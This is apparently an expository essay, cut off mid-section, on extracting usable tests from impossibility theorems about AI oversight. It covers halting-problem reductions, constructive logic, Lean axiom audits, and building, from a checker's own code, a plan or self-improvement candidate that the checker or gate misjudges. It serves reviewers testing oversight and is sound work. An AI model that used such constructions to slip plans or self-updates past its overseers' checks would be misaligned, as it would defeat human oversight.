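# Turning nonconstructive impossibility results about AI oversight into usable tests

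## What an impossibility theorem about oversight says, and what it may leave out

An impossibility theorem proves that no method of a stated kind can do a stated job in every case. In AI oversight, the job is usually to tell acceptable systems from unacceptable ones by reading their code, testing them or watching them run. The mathematics goes back to the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel proved limits on formal proof and Alan Turing proved limits on computation. Over the past decade, researchers have applied both to AI. A typical conclusion is that any checking procedure will approve some unsafe system or refuse some safe one. Often the proof does not identify the system, the input that would expose it, or how long one would have to wait for the failure to appear. A proof that included such an example would also give people who review AI systems a test they could use. Logicians have spent decades developing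 methods to tell whether a proof contains such an example and to extract it, but hardly anyone has yet applied them to theorems about oversight.

### A plan, a rule and a checker

Suppose an AI assistant writes small programs and submits them for execution, and one operation is forbidden, such as deleting the backups. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies this set-up and calls the forbidden operation "opening the safe". Each submitted program is a *plan*. A *checker* is a program that judges, from code or behaviour, whether another system complies with a requirement. Here, the checker reads the plan's code and must determine whether the plan will ever perform the forbidden operation. The assistant can use a programming language that expresses any computation, and there is no limit on how long a plan may run.

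No checker gets every plan right. For any program M and input w, a machine can write a plan that simulates M on w and performs the forbidden operation if the simulation stops. The simulated program cannot affect anything outside the simulation, so the plan breaks the rule exactly when M stops on w. A checker that judged all such plans correctly would reveal, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. That is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program solves it. (If some program D did, one could write a second program that runs D on its own code, loops forever if D predicts that it will stop, and stops if D predicts that it will loop. D would be wrong about that second program.) Computer scientists call this kind of translation, from a problem known to be unsolvable into a new one, a reduction. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian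 and colleagues, 2016) gives this reduction with a routine that harms humans in place of the forbidden operation.

A checker is *sound* if it never approves a violating plan, and *complete* if it approves every compliant one. It can easily be sound by refusing every plan, or complete by approving every plan. The reduction rules out a checker that has both properties and always answers. This affects how to read the title of the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The theorem depends on the requirement to let the machine act when there is no reason to predict harm. Without that requirement, leaving the machine switched off would count as containment, even though this would prevent any good it might have done.

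A set of plans is *decidable* if some program can correctly determine, for every plan, whether it belongs to the set. A set is *confirmable* if some program eventually returns yes for every member and never returns yes for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The violating plans are not decidable, but they are confirmable, because a program can run each plan and return yes if the plan performs the forbidden operation. If that happens at step 4,000, anyone can check the violation by running the plan again for 4,000 steps. The compliant plans are not confirmable. If they were, a program could search for proof of violation and proof of compliance side by side on any plan. One search would always succeed, so the program would be the perfect checker that the reduction rules out.

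A *monitor* is a checker that watches a system while it runs. For this rule, the obvious monitor sounds an alarm when the forbidden operation occurs, so it never gives a false alarm. But however many steps pass without an alarm, the operation could still occur on the next one. Pérez-Acle writes that watching catches every unsafe plan, but that no method clears every safe one.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this result from the forbidden operation to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for all programs, whether they have such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a particular instruction, which a checker can determine by reading the code.

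Both results concern arbitrary programs, so they need not hold for a restricted class of programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the limit but points out that it does not apply to systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of L bits, so a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs, though this would be impractical. Plans can also be checked if there is a deadline of T steps, because one can run a plan for T steps and see whether it performs the forbidden operation.

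### "For all", "there exists", and their order

Suppose B(p, t) means that plan p has performed the forbidden operation within t steps. A single value of t for which B(p, t) is true is enough to catch a violation. Clearing the plan requires showing that B(p, t) is false for every t, and no finite set of values covers every t.

When a statement contains both phrases, their order changes its meaning. Pérez-Acle also treats the rule that the plan must eventually answer every request, which means that for every request there exists a time by which the plan has answered it. With the two phrases swapped, the rule requires a single time by which the plan has answered every request. A plan that takes n seconds to answer the nth request satisfies the first rule but not the second.

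The rule about answers is also harder to check than the ban on an operation, because neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. Past answers don't show that the next request will be answered, and a request still waiting may be answered a moment later. The halting problem shows that no better form of evidence would solve this. A plan could ignore the request, run M on w, and answer only if that run stops. This plan violates the rule exactly when M runs forever on w, which no program can confirm for every M and w.

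The impossibility theorem states that for every checker there is a plan it misjudges. There is no single plan that every checker misjudges, because either the checker that approves everything or the checker that refuses everything is right about any given plan. A longer list of plans doesn't help, since for any finite list some checker simply stores the correct answers. A user of the theorem therefore needs a method that takes a particular checker and returns a plan that checker gets wrong, rather than a fixed test suite.

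A plan can comply or not without anyone knowing which. In an example from Pérez-Acle, the plan checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It complies exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open in November 2026. Pérez-Acle's claim that no rulebook can certify the plan unless someone proves the conjecture is slightly too strong, because a rulebook that just lists this plan as safe is sound if the conjecture holds, although we would have no reason to trust it.

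### Three things a user might want

Someone running a review learns little from knowing only that every checker errs somewhere. Three additions could make the theorem useful.

The first is a *witness*, a concrete object that makes an existence claim true. Here, it would be a plan that the given checker gets wrong. The reduction does not directly supply one. It shows that if the checker were right about every plan of the form "run M on w, then act", the halting problem would be solvable. The checker must therefore be wrong about at least one such plan, but the proof does not identify its M and w. Pérez-Acle closes this gap by also constructing, from a checker's own code, a plan that the checker gets wrong. Brute-force search is less certain to find one. By Markov's principle, a search must succeed if it is impossible for every case to fail, but the principle applies only where each case can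 be checked, and a checker's mistakes are only partly checkable. Running an approved plan may expose a violation, but no general procedure shows that a refused plan would have caused none.

The second is a *bound*, a computable limit on where a witness must lie, such as how many steps to test or how many samples to draw. No such bound exists for plans with no time limit. If a formula could take a plan's length and give a number of steps within which any violation must occur, a checker could run each plan for that long and always be right, which the theorem rules out. Such a formula would have to give enormous numbers even for very short programs. Alfonseca and colleagues quote the 2016 records for the longest known runs of tiny abstract machines that eventually stop, which were 47,176,870 steps with five working states and more than 10^36534 with six.

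Tests do much better on random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, each 4 to 24 instructions long, and found about 1.6% unsafe. At every program length, the median first violation came between steps 2 and 6, and tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs. But the Goldbach plan passed the same kind of test at every length tried, up to a million steps. These figures come from random instructions rather than code written by AI agents, so they don't give a failure rate for deployed systems. They do show that the theorem matters mainly for plans that someone has written or selected to outlast the test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) similarly notes that recent limits on verification are worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system is hard to check.

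The third thing a proof might yield is a monitor, a procedure that keeps working as evidence arrives, with no deadline for finishing. The alarm described above is a monitor for the ban on an operation. No monitor for the rule about answers catches every violation without false alarms. One could flag every request that has waited more than an hour, but that enforces a different rule, one with a deadline, and will sometimes flag a plan that was merely slow. Having one of the three does not guarantee having the others. For the forbidden operation, a user can have a witness against a given checker and a monitor for violations, but still have no bound on how long to watch.

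### A proof that gives no example

A proof can establish that something exists without producing it, and this is easiest to see in an example from outside AI. An irrational number, such as √2, is one that can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives the standard proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The proof considers two cases, one where √2^√2 is rational and one where it is irrational.

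- Suppose √2^√2 is rational. Then √2 raised to the power √2 is already an example.
- Suppose √2^√2 is irrational. Then raise it to the power √2. The exponents multiply, so the result is √2^(√2·√2) = √2^2 = 2, which is rational.

One of the two cases must hold, so an example exists. But the proof does not show which case holds, so it leaves the reader with two candidate pairs of numbers. Logicians call a proof *nonconstructive* if it shows that something exists without giving a method for producing it. This proof is nonconstructive because it assumes that √2^√2 is either rational or irrational without providing a way to tell which. Similarly, one of two trivial checkers judges the Goldbach plan correctly, but the argument does not show which one.

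The proof still narrows an infinite search to two candidate pairs, without identifying which one works. Testing whether √2^√2 is rational would settle that, and in 1930 Rodion Kuzmin proved that it is irrational, so the second pair works. A much easier proof gives a different example. Raising √2 to the power log₂9, the exponent that turns 2 into 9, gives √9, or 3. And log₂9 is irrational, because if it were a fraction p/q, then 2^p would equal 9^q, which is impossible because one is even and the other is odd. So "nonconstructive" describes a particular proof, and the same theorem may have another proof that provides an example.

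Splits of this kind also occur in the theory of computation, where many oversight theorems get their methods. *What Makes a Constructive Proof?* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes Kannan's theorem that a class of problems somewhat broader than those whose solutions are easy to check contains a problem too hard for circuits of a certain size. Either a standard logic problem called SAT is already that hard and serves as the example, or it is not and a different problem does. Later researchers wrote down a single problem that works in both cases, but their proof that it works still treats the two cases separately. A reader commented on the post that a general theorem of logic would make one of these later proofs constructive. That dispute is secondary for a tester, who can use a concrete plan that defeats a checker even if the proof that it must do so is nonconstructive.

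These questions now apply to many theorems about AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) listed more than forty limits relevant to the field, several of them without a rigorous proof. At least eight papers on the limits of verifying, testing or filtering AI systems followed in 2025 and 2026, including *The Alignment Trap* (2025), *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) and *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026). Such theorems rest on four kinds of argument: self-reference, counting, mathematical limits, and unproven hardness assumptions. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses self-reference, with a program built around the system that has to judge it. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses counting, comparing a finite number of queries with the places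 where a fault could be. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) comes closest to an argument from limits, with a system that passes inspection at every stage yet persistently violates its requirement. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on cryptographic assumptions, so its theorem about filters holds only if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

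## Finding the step where a proof claims existence without an example

The proof about √2^√2 gives no example because of one step, the claim that the number is either rational or irrational. Proofs of oversight theorems contain steps of the same kind, and anyone who wants to turn such a proof into a test has to find them first. Some mathematicians learned to recognise these steps because they thought the steps were mistakes.

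### Brouwer's objection and Hilbert's reply

In a 1908 paper on the unreliability of the principles of logic, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer objected to the law of excluded middle, which holds that either a statement or its negation is true. One can find out which is true of a finite collection by checking every member, but nobody can finish checking an infinite one, and Brouwer thought mathematicians had applied the law to infinite collections without justification. His position became known as intuitionism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics*, it accepts infinity only as finite objects that one can always extend. The log of a running program fits that description, since it has finitely many entries and there may always be another.

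In the early 1930s Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov turned this view into rules. The Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov reading explains each logical word by what counts as a proof:

- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B, and it is clear which.
- A proof of "there exists an x with property P" is a particular x and a proof that it has P.
- A proof of "A implies B" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B.
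- A proof of "every x has property P" is a method for turning any x into a proof that it has P.
- A proof of "not A" is a method for turning any proof of A into a contradiction.

Logicians later made "method" precise by requiring a program, called a realizer. Under this reading, excluded middle would be a program that proves or refutes any given statement. Turing's theorem rules out such a program even for statements about whether programs stop.

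In a 1921 essay, Hermann Weyl, who sided with Brouwer for a while, compared a bare existence claim to a piece of paper that announces a treasure without giving its location. In *Foundations of Constructive Analysis* (1967), Errett Bishop held that someone who proves that a whole number exists should show how to find it. He rebuilt much of analysis to that standard, which weakened the suspicion that little mathematics could meet it. Bishop's version of constructive mathematics suits a tester better than Brouwer's because it requires no philosophy of the mind and a classical mathematician can accept all its theorems.

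David Hilbert thought mathematics would lose too much by giving up excluded middle. In a 1927 lecture he compared it to an astronomer giving up the telescope. He had good reason to value the method, having used it around 1890 to prove that certain families of algebraic expressions can all be built from a finite set, without producing the set. That proof gave algebraists a reason to look for the set, and a few years later Hilbert published a further proof that led to a way of computing it.

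Hilbert also defended nonconstructive proofs in principle. If a consistent formal system proves that every whole number passes some mechanical check, then every number does pass, however abstract the proof, because a number that failed would supply a calculation contradicting the theorem. Hilbert hoped to prove consistency by elementary means. Gödel's 1931 theorem ruled that out, but much of the defence survives. Later results, including Gödel's Dialectica interpretation, show that in ordinary arithmetic any classical proof that every x has a y passing a mechanical check contains a program for finding y. Nonconstructive steps therefore cause problems mainly where no program can perform the final check, as is the case for many statements about safety.

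Current proof-writing software takes a position between the two camps. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write computer-checked proofs. *Axioms and Computation*, part of its documentation, describes the classical attitude as a separation of concerns, in which people write programs in one language but remain free to reason about them nonconstructively. A review team can adopt the same attitude, as long as it ends up with something it can run.

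### Weak counterexamples and the Goldbach plan

Brouwer could not refute excluded middle for any particular statement A, because the refutation would contradict itself. If "A or not A" were false, then A could not hold, since A would make the disjunction true. But then "not A" would hold, which also makes the disjunction true. He therefore used weak counterexamples, which take an open problem and show that anyone who asserts a given classical principle would have to have solved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weak Counterexamples* uses Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody can yet assert constructively that it is true or false.

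The same problem arises in oversight with the plan g, which opens a safe when it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. To assert constructively that g is either safe or unsafe, a reviewer needs either a proof of the conjecture or a counterexample to it. A proof that begins "g is either safe or unsafe" therefore uses information that no reviewer has. This does not give g a third status between safe and unsafe.

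The conjecture was still open in early December 2026. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18 (*An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, 2026). That November preprint announces a full proof, but *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), posted on December 4, still treated the statement as a conjecture. Partial results don't clear g either. *6 powers of 2 in the Linnik–Goldbach problem* (2026) proves that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two primes and at most six powers of 2. The theorem asserts that a threshold N₀ exists without stating its value, so it too claims existence without an example.

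A weak counterexample works only while the problem it relies on remains open. Mathematicians can restate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, as an inequality that every whole number must satisfy. A plan that opens the safe on finding a number that breaks the inequality was in the same position as g until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof in Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, so a reviewer can now approve that plan and attach a certificate. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had also proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats.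 If Goldbach's conjecture itself is settled, one can replace it with another open problem, as van Atten (2020) points out in *Supplement to Luitzen Egbertus Jan Brouwer*.

Brouwer also used open problems to define real numbers, and the same technique works for risk scores. Give g a score of 0 if it never opens the safe, and 1/2^k if it first opens the safe at step k. Running g for long enough gives the score to any desired accuracy. For example, if g runs for 100 steps without opening the safe, its score is below 1/2^100. But determining whether the score is exactly 0 still requires settling Goldbach's conjecture, so a reviewer can estimate the risk as precisely as they like without knowing whether it is zero.

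Strong counterexamples go further and refute a general law. Van Atten shows that in Brouwer's theory, assuming that every real number is either rational or irrational leads to a contradiction. The √2^√2 proof applied this law to one number. The refutation depends on Brouwer's principles about the continuum, which classical mathematicians reject, so it would be a poor basis for an argument about AI systems.

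### "No perfect checker exists" and "every checker errs"

People often treat these two claims as one, and in classical logic they are equivalent. Their proofs can deliver quite different things.

"No perfect checker exists" is a negation. The usual proof assumes a perfect checker, uses it to solve the halting problem and reaches a contradiction. Intuitionists accept this form of argument, though readers sometimes suppose otherwise because it looks like proof by contradiction. On the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov reading, a proof of "not A" consists of exactly this kind of derivation of a contradiction from A. Intuitionists do reject assuming "not A", reaching a contradiction and concluding A.

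"Every checker errs on some plan" is an existence claim about each checker. To get it from the negation, one must go from "this checker can't be right about every plan" to "here is a plan it gets wrong". Markov's principle, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Markov Jr., covers the cases where a program can check each candidate. For a checkable property P of whole numbers, it is written

¬∀n ¬P(n) → ∃n P(n).

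The corresponding program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number with property P. Markov accepted the principle that such a search must end if it can't go on forever. Brouwer's followers did not, and Bishop avoided using it because it doesn't show how long the search will take. A tester has less reason to object, since a search that is certain to end is a test procedure, even if nobody knows how long it will run.

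Whether Markov's principle applies depends on the kind of error. Suppose a checker always answers and approves every compliant plan. The reduction from the halting problem then shows that the checker cannot refuse every violating plan. An example of this error is a plan p and a number t such that the checker approves p and p performs the forbidden operation within t steps. A program can test any such pair, so by Markov's principle a search through all pairs eventually finds a plan that the checker should have refused.

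If the checker is instead sound and refuses whatever it can't clear, its errors are refusals of compliant plans. Compliance is not confirmable, so a search could pass over any number of real errors without confirming one, and Markov's principle doesn't apply. This is inconvenient because a cautious reviewer would want a sound checker.

Restating the theorem sometimes helps. If a plan stops, anyone can run it to the end and see whether it broke the rule, so every error about a plan that stops is checkable. A checker that always answers must err on some plan that stops, and we can prove this by building such a plan from the checker's own code. A tester should therefore search over pairs of a plan and a number of steps within which it stops, which will catch wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals. If a checker may never answer, the tester needs a witness that comes with its own proof,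 because no finite wait distinguishes a checker that will never answer from one that is slow.

### One right action per situation, one policy for all of them

An argument from online discussion of AI alignment concerns the order of "for all" and "there exists". Write R(s, a) for "action a satisfies the relevant values in situation s". Many people would grant that every situation has some acceptable action:

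∀s ∃a R(s, a).

An aligned system needs more, namely a single policy f that picks an acceptable action every time:

∃f ∀s R(s, f(s)).

The writer contends that discussions of alignment move from claiming that a suitable choice exists in each case to assuming a single function f that makes all the choices. Classical mathematicians can justify this step with the axiom of choice, but constructive logic doesn't allow it until someone builds f. One reader asked whether the argument was an appeal to Rice's theorem. The standard answer to that theorem is that developers need to judge only the programs they build, not every possible program. The writer replied that restricting the class of programs is useful, but that someone must still justify a claim about one system across an open-ended range of situations. Choosing which situations and criteria count would bring the difficulty back.

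The gatekeeper from the impossibility theorem is an example of this gap. The situations are submitted plans, and the actions are "approve" and "refuse". In classical logic, for every plan one of the two actions is right, so a function that always picks the right one exists, but no program computes it.

The diagnosis of where the reasoning fails is less convincing. A constructive proof that every situation has an acceptable action would already be a method for turning a situation into an action. When situations are finite pieces of data, the policy follows almost at once. A constructivist would not grant the premise, because nobody can prove constructively that every plan has a right verdict, and g is enough to show why. So it is more useful to ask a proponent how they know that each situation has an acceptable action than to accuse them of swapping quantifiers. If they know because a program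 can list the possible actions and check each one before the system acts, then trying them in order until one passes is a policy that works in every situation.

The reply about restricting the class is also stronger than the writer allows. With finitely many inputs and a deadline, the limits from self-reference no longer apply. Somebody still has to show that those inputs match what the system will meet in use, but that is an empirical question that no impossibility theorem can settle. The argument establishes that acceptable actions can exist without a program to find them, but not that a particular system lacks a good policy. The writer concedes that a general proof in either direction would need substantial assumptions about structure.

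In one important case the exchange is legitimate and produces a number. Suppose a system emits one of finitely many outputs at each step, and every endless sequence of outputs would eventually set off a given alarm. Then some single N works for all sequences, meaning that each one sets off the alarm within N steps. Brouwer accepted the principle behind this, which he called the fan theorem. To find N, a program lists all sequences of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, stopping at the first length where every sequence has set off the alarm. With two possible outputs and N = 40, the last list has about a trillion entries, so finding N can be impractical. The theorem doesn't help with the plan that takes n seconds to answer the nth request, because there are infinitely many possible requests.

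### Sorting a theorem before trying to use it

The procedure below puts together standard tests from logic. It does not come from the literature on oversight.

1. Write the conclusion with its quantifiers in order, including those hidden in ordinary words. "Unsafe" hides "there exists a step", "safe" hides "for every step", and "always answers" hides both.
2. Ask whether a program can check what remains once all the quantifiers are outside.
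3. Go through the proof and mark each use of excluded middle, choice, compactness, counting or a hardness assumption.
4. Name the product to expect: a witness, a bound or a monitor. For a claim that something never happens, the proof itself may be all there is to get.

For the claim that a checker C errs on some plan, the first step gives this statement: there exists a plan p such that either (1) C approves p and, for some t, p performs the forbidden operation within t steps, or (2) C refuses p and, for every t, p does not perform it within t steps. The "for every t" in case 2 is the warning sign, because it prevents a search from confirming that a refusal was wrong.

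Excluded middle usually appears as a division into cases, or as "suppose not" in a proof whose goal is an existence claim. A division is harmless if a program can tell which case holds, for instance whether a number is even. If it can't, the proof may still give a short list of candidates, as with the two pairs of irrational numbers, and a tester can often try them all.

Choice appears in phrases like "for each n, pick a system that fails test n". It is harmless when the candidates are numbered and a program can recognise a suitable one, because the program can go through them in order and take the first suitable one. Choice is much harder to remove when the proof picks, without a rule, from collections of infinite objects, such as all possible endless behaviours.

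Compactness arguments show that something holds for an infinite whole because it holds for every finite part. A typical one starts from a tree of possible behaviours in which each behaviour has finitely many continuations. If some behaviour of every finite length passes all the tests, then some endless behaviour passes them all. The proof follows the tree upwards and at each fork takes a branch with infinitely many continuations above it. No program can recognise such a branch in general, and logicians have built trees that a program can generate but whose endless branches no program can follow. Readers should therefore not expect such a proof to provide an example of an endless behaviour. The contrapositive, known as the fan theorem, is a more promising source of tests because it gives a bound on how long any behaviour can keep passing if every endless behaviour eventually fails.

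Counting is the easiest of these steps to turn into an example when everything is finite. If 101 faults lie in 100 components, some component has at least two, and a program can search for it. If infinitely many faults lie in 100 components, some component has infinitely many, but no finite inspection can show which one. A counting proof about queries, such as Agarwal's, naturally yields a sample size.

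A hardness assumption is a premise such as "no efficient algorithm solves this problem". The proof usually turns a successful filter or checker into an efficient algorithm for that problem. This conversion may be an explicit program even though the theorem names no input on which the filter fails. Any test derived from the proof will depend on the assumption, so a reviewer should write the two down together.

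A marked step may turn out to be unnecessary. To prove that no program can confirm every computation that runs forever, Pérez-Acle uses the argument that runs two searches side by side. The claim that one of them would always succeed is an instance of Markov's principle. A direct argument needs neither that principle nor a division into cases. Suppose a program R confirms exactly the computations that run forever. Let G be a program that runs R on G's own computation and stops if R confirms that G runs forever. If G stops, R was wrong to confirm that G runs forever. So G runs forever. But then R must confirm this, which makes G stop, a contradiction. G is explicit once someone supplies R.

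### What a Lean check leaves open

In late 2026, a theorem about oversight may well arrive as a file that Lean has accepted. Acceptance means that the proof follows Lean's rules, which permit nonconstructive steps. The certification of the Riemann proof shows what such a check normally covers. Reviewers confirmed that the formal statement was correct, that the library compiled, that the compiled theorem matched the statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. They did not check whether the proof was constructive. That doesn't matter for the Riemann hypothesis, which doesn't claim that an example exists. But a theorem that every monitor misses some violation could pass the same four checks without giving a tester a violation to try.

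The statement is worth checking first. Karazoupis wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, replacing an exact equation with a subtraction that returns zero instead of a negative number, so the pair 3 and 3 satisfied the formula for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof checkers accepted it. Someone who trusted the file without checking the statement would have cleared g because of it.

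In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name, placed after the theorem, lists every axiom the proof uses, including those it inherits from earlier theorems. An entry called `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. The relevant entry here is `Classical.choice`, which produces a member of a collection from the fact that the collection has one. Lean's documentation describes this as "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation". Lean also derives excluded middle from `Classical.choice` and two other axioms, so a proof that uses excluded middle normally lists `Classical.choice` too. The official Lean guide to validating proofs classes all three axioms as benign, which they are if the only concern is whether the theorem is true.

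A `Classical.choice` entry is a reason to look further, but it doesn't settle whether a proof lacks an example. Lean's *Axioms* gives the example of `nextOdd`, a function that returns the next odd number together with a proof that the number is odd. The report for `nextOdd` includes `Classical.choice`, but the function still returns 5 when given 4, because choice occurs only in the proof and the compiler generates no code for proofs. If a function used choice to produce its answer, Lean would reject it unless it were marked `noncomputable`.

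False alarms are common because much of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, depends on the axiom of choice. *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean* (2026) found that even the definition of addition for fractions depended on it, and the project removed the axiom from more than sixteen thousand definitions and theorems. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) counted 171,522 of Mathlib's 471,260 declarations as dependent on choice, but stressed that this describes only the recorded proofs, since a theorem may have another proof that avoids the axiom. Gonzalez (2026), in *gonzalgo*, found a higher share, 61.0%, by counting only theorems in a larger collection. Only 144 entries in that collection used the axiom directly, and the other dependent entries inherited it.

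Gonzalez's tool also prints the shortest path from a theorem to the axiom and labels each link by whether it passes through a statement or a proof. Rewriting a proof may remove a link that passes through it, but removing a link through a statement changes what the theorem means. In 276 cases the tool traced a needless use of choice to `omega`, a routine that automatically proves simple facts about whole numbers. A tester who finds choice in an oversight proof should rule out causes like this before concluding that the argument is nonconstructive.

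Authors can make the audit easier. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026), a formal proof that standard set theory without the axiom of choice is consistent, avoids Mathlib, which uses choice so freely that the axiom report would have been uninformative. It also lists excluded middle as a hypothesis of each theorem that needs it, so a reader can see where it is used. The axiom report for the main theorem is then empty even though the proof uses excluded middle, which is a good reason to read the hypotheses too.

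Even a proof that doesn't use the axiom of choice doesn't automatically give a program its example. Lean treats an ordinary "there exists" theorem as a fact and doesn't let a program extract the object from it. An author who wants a test should instead state the result as a function that takes a checker and returns a plan, together with a proof that the checker gets the plan wrong. When errors are checkable, Mathlib's function `Nat.find` is easier to use. It takes a checkable property and a proof that some number has it, then searches upwards from zero. The proof can be nonconstructive, because the program uses it only to guarantee that the search will end. This is an application of Markov's principle, and it has the usual drawback that nobody knows in advance how long the search will take.

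### Which method fits which step

| Step in the proof | Product to expect | Extraction method |
|---|---|---|
| A program built from the checker's own code | A plan that this checker gets wrong | Carry out the construction on the checker |
| "It can't be right about every plan", where errors are checkable | A witness, with no limit on the search time | Search, relying on Markov's principle |
| "It can't be right about every plan", where errors are not checkable | Only the negation | Restate the theorem for plans that stop, or build a witness directly |
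| Every step constructive | A program that computes the object | Realizability |
| Excluded middle on an undecided question | A few candidates, or a function that answers challenges | Try the candidates; otherwise negative translation and the Dialectica interpretation |
| Choice from numbered candidates that a program can check | A program that makes the choices | Take the first suitable candidate, then apply realizability |
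| Choice among infinite objects | Often nothing until someone changes the proof | Replace the choice with a definite rule, or try the Dialectica interpretation |
| Compactness, where every endless run sets off an alarm | A bound on the waiting time | Search length by length, or proof mining |
| Compactness, used to obtain an endless run | Finite runs of any requested length | Proof mining |
| Finite counting or averaging | A sample size, or a finite list that contains a witness | Work through the count with explicit numbers |
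| A limit or a long-run average | A bound on when a stable stretch occurs | Proof mining, in the form of metastability |
| A hardness assumption | Inputs that defeat a given efficient checker, if the assumption holds | Look for a refuter |

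## Building the program that a given checker gets wrong

The reduction from the halting problem shows that every checker errs on some plan, but does not identify that plan. Proofs by self-reference build the plan from the checker's own code, so anyone who has the code can follow the same steps to produce a test file to submit to the checker.

### How a program can use its own code

The plan has to run the checker on the plan's own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that this is possible, even though the code seems to need a finished copy of itself. The theorem states that for any computation one might perform on a program's code, there is a program that performs it on its own code. Moschovakis (2010) notes in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that Kleene's complete proof took two lines.

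Every program is a finite text, so we can number them all. Let {e}(x) be the result of running program number e on input x. The proof needs a routine S that fixes a program's first input by a simple edit to its text, so that {S(e, y)}(x) = {e}(y, x). Let f(z, x) be the desired computation on code z and ordinary input x.

1. Write a program e that takes inputs t and x and computes f(S(t, t), x).
2. Let z = S(e, e), which is program e with its own number filled in for t.
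3. Then {z}(x) = {e}(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

Program z applies f to its own code. The proof requires no search, and a short script can carry out all three steps. With a suitable f, z prints its own text. According to Moschovakis, when students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he said he just "fiddled around" with the properties of S.

### The plan that does the opposite

Suppose the checker C always answers. Let f turn any plan e into a program that runs C on e, performs the forbidden operation and stops if C approves, and stops without performing it if C refuses. The recursion theorem then gives a plan d that behaves like f(d), so d runs C on its own code.

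- If C approves d, then d performs the forbidden operation, so C has approved a violating plan.
- If C refuses d, then d stops without performing it, so C has refused a compliant plan.

C is wrong in both cases, and running it once on d shows which error it makes. Since d always stops, anyone can confirm the error by running d to the end.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same construction to AI agents that propose updates to themselves, with an automated gate that accepts or rejects each update. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. The new candidate runs the gate on the proposal to install that candidate, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects, so it is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this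 result is close to Rice's theorem, but their proof also produces a candidate that the gate gets wrong, whereas Rice's theorem only rules out a perfect gate.

The impossibility also holds for an easier task, in which a search procedure gets a list of proposals and has to return one improvement if the list contains any. Every such procedure fails on some list, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. In the list that defeats it, the first proposal scores 0 if the procedure returns it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of the current agent. If the procedure returns the first proposal, that proposal is not an improvement; otherwise, it is the only improvement and the procedure has missed it.

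### Five sets that no program can confirm

Pérez-Acle examines three rules: the ban on an operation, the requirement to answer every request, and confidentiality. For confidentiality, the plan receives a secret bit and must publish the same sequence of values whether the bit is 0 or 1. An observer sees what the plan publishes but not when, and can't tell whether a silent plan has stopped or is still working.

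Each rule divides plans into compliant and violating ones, which makes six sets. Pérez-Acle's first theorem is that only the set of plans that violate the ban is confirmable. For each of the other five sets, the proof builds a plan around an arbitrary program M and input w so that the plan belongs to the set exactly when M runs forever on w. A program that confirmed the set would then confirm every computation that runs forever, which no program can do. The plans for compliance with the ban and for failure to answer appeared earlier. The other three follow.

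- Keeping the secret: the plan simulates M on w and publishes the secret bit if the simulation stops. If M runs forever, both reports are empty and the plan complies.
- Leaking the secret: if the bit is 0, the plan publishes 0 at once. If it is 1, the plan publishes 0 only after the simulation of M stops. If M runs forever, one report contains a 0 and the other is empty.
- Answering every request: on request n, the plan simulates M for n steps. It answers if M is still running and loops forever if M has stopped. If M stops at step s, every request from s onwards goes unanswered.

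Like the original reduction, these proofs don't identify a plan that a given checker gets wrong. Pérez-Acle provides one with a further construction.

### A compliant plan that a sound checker misses

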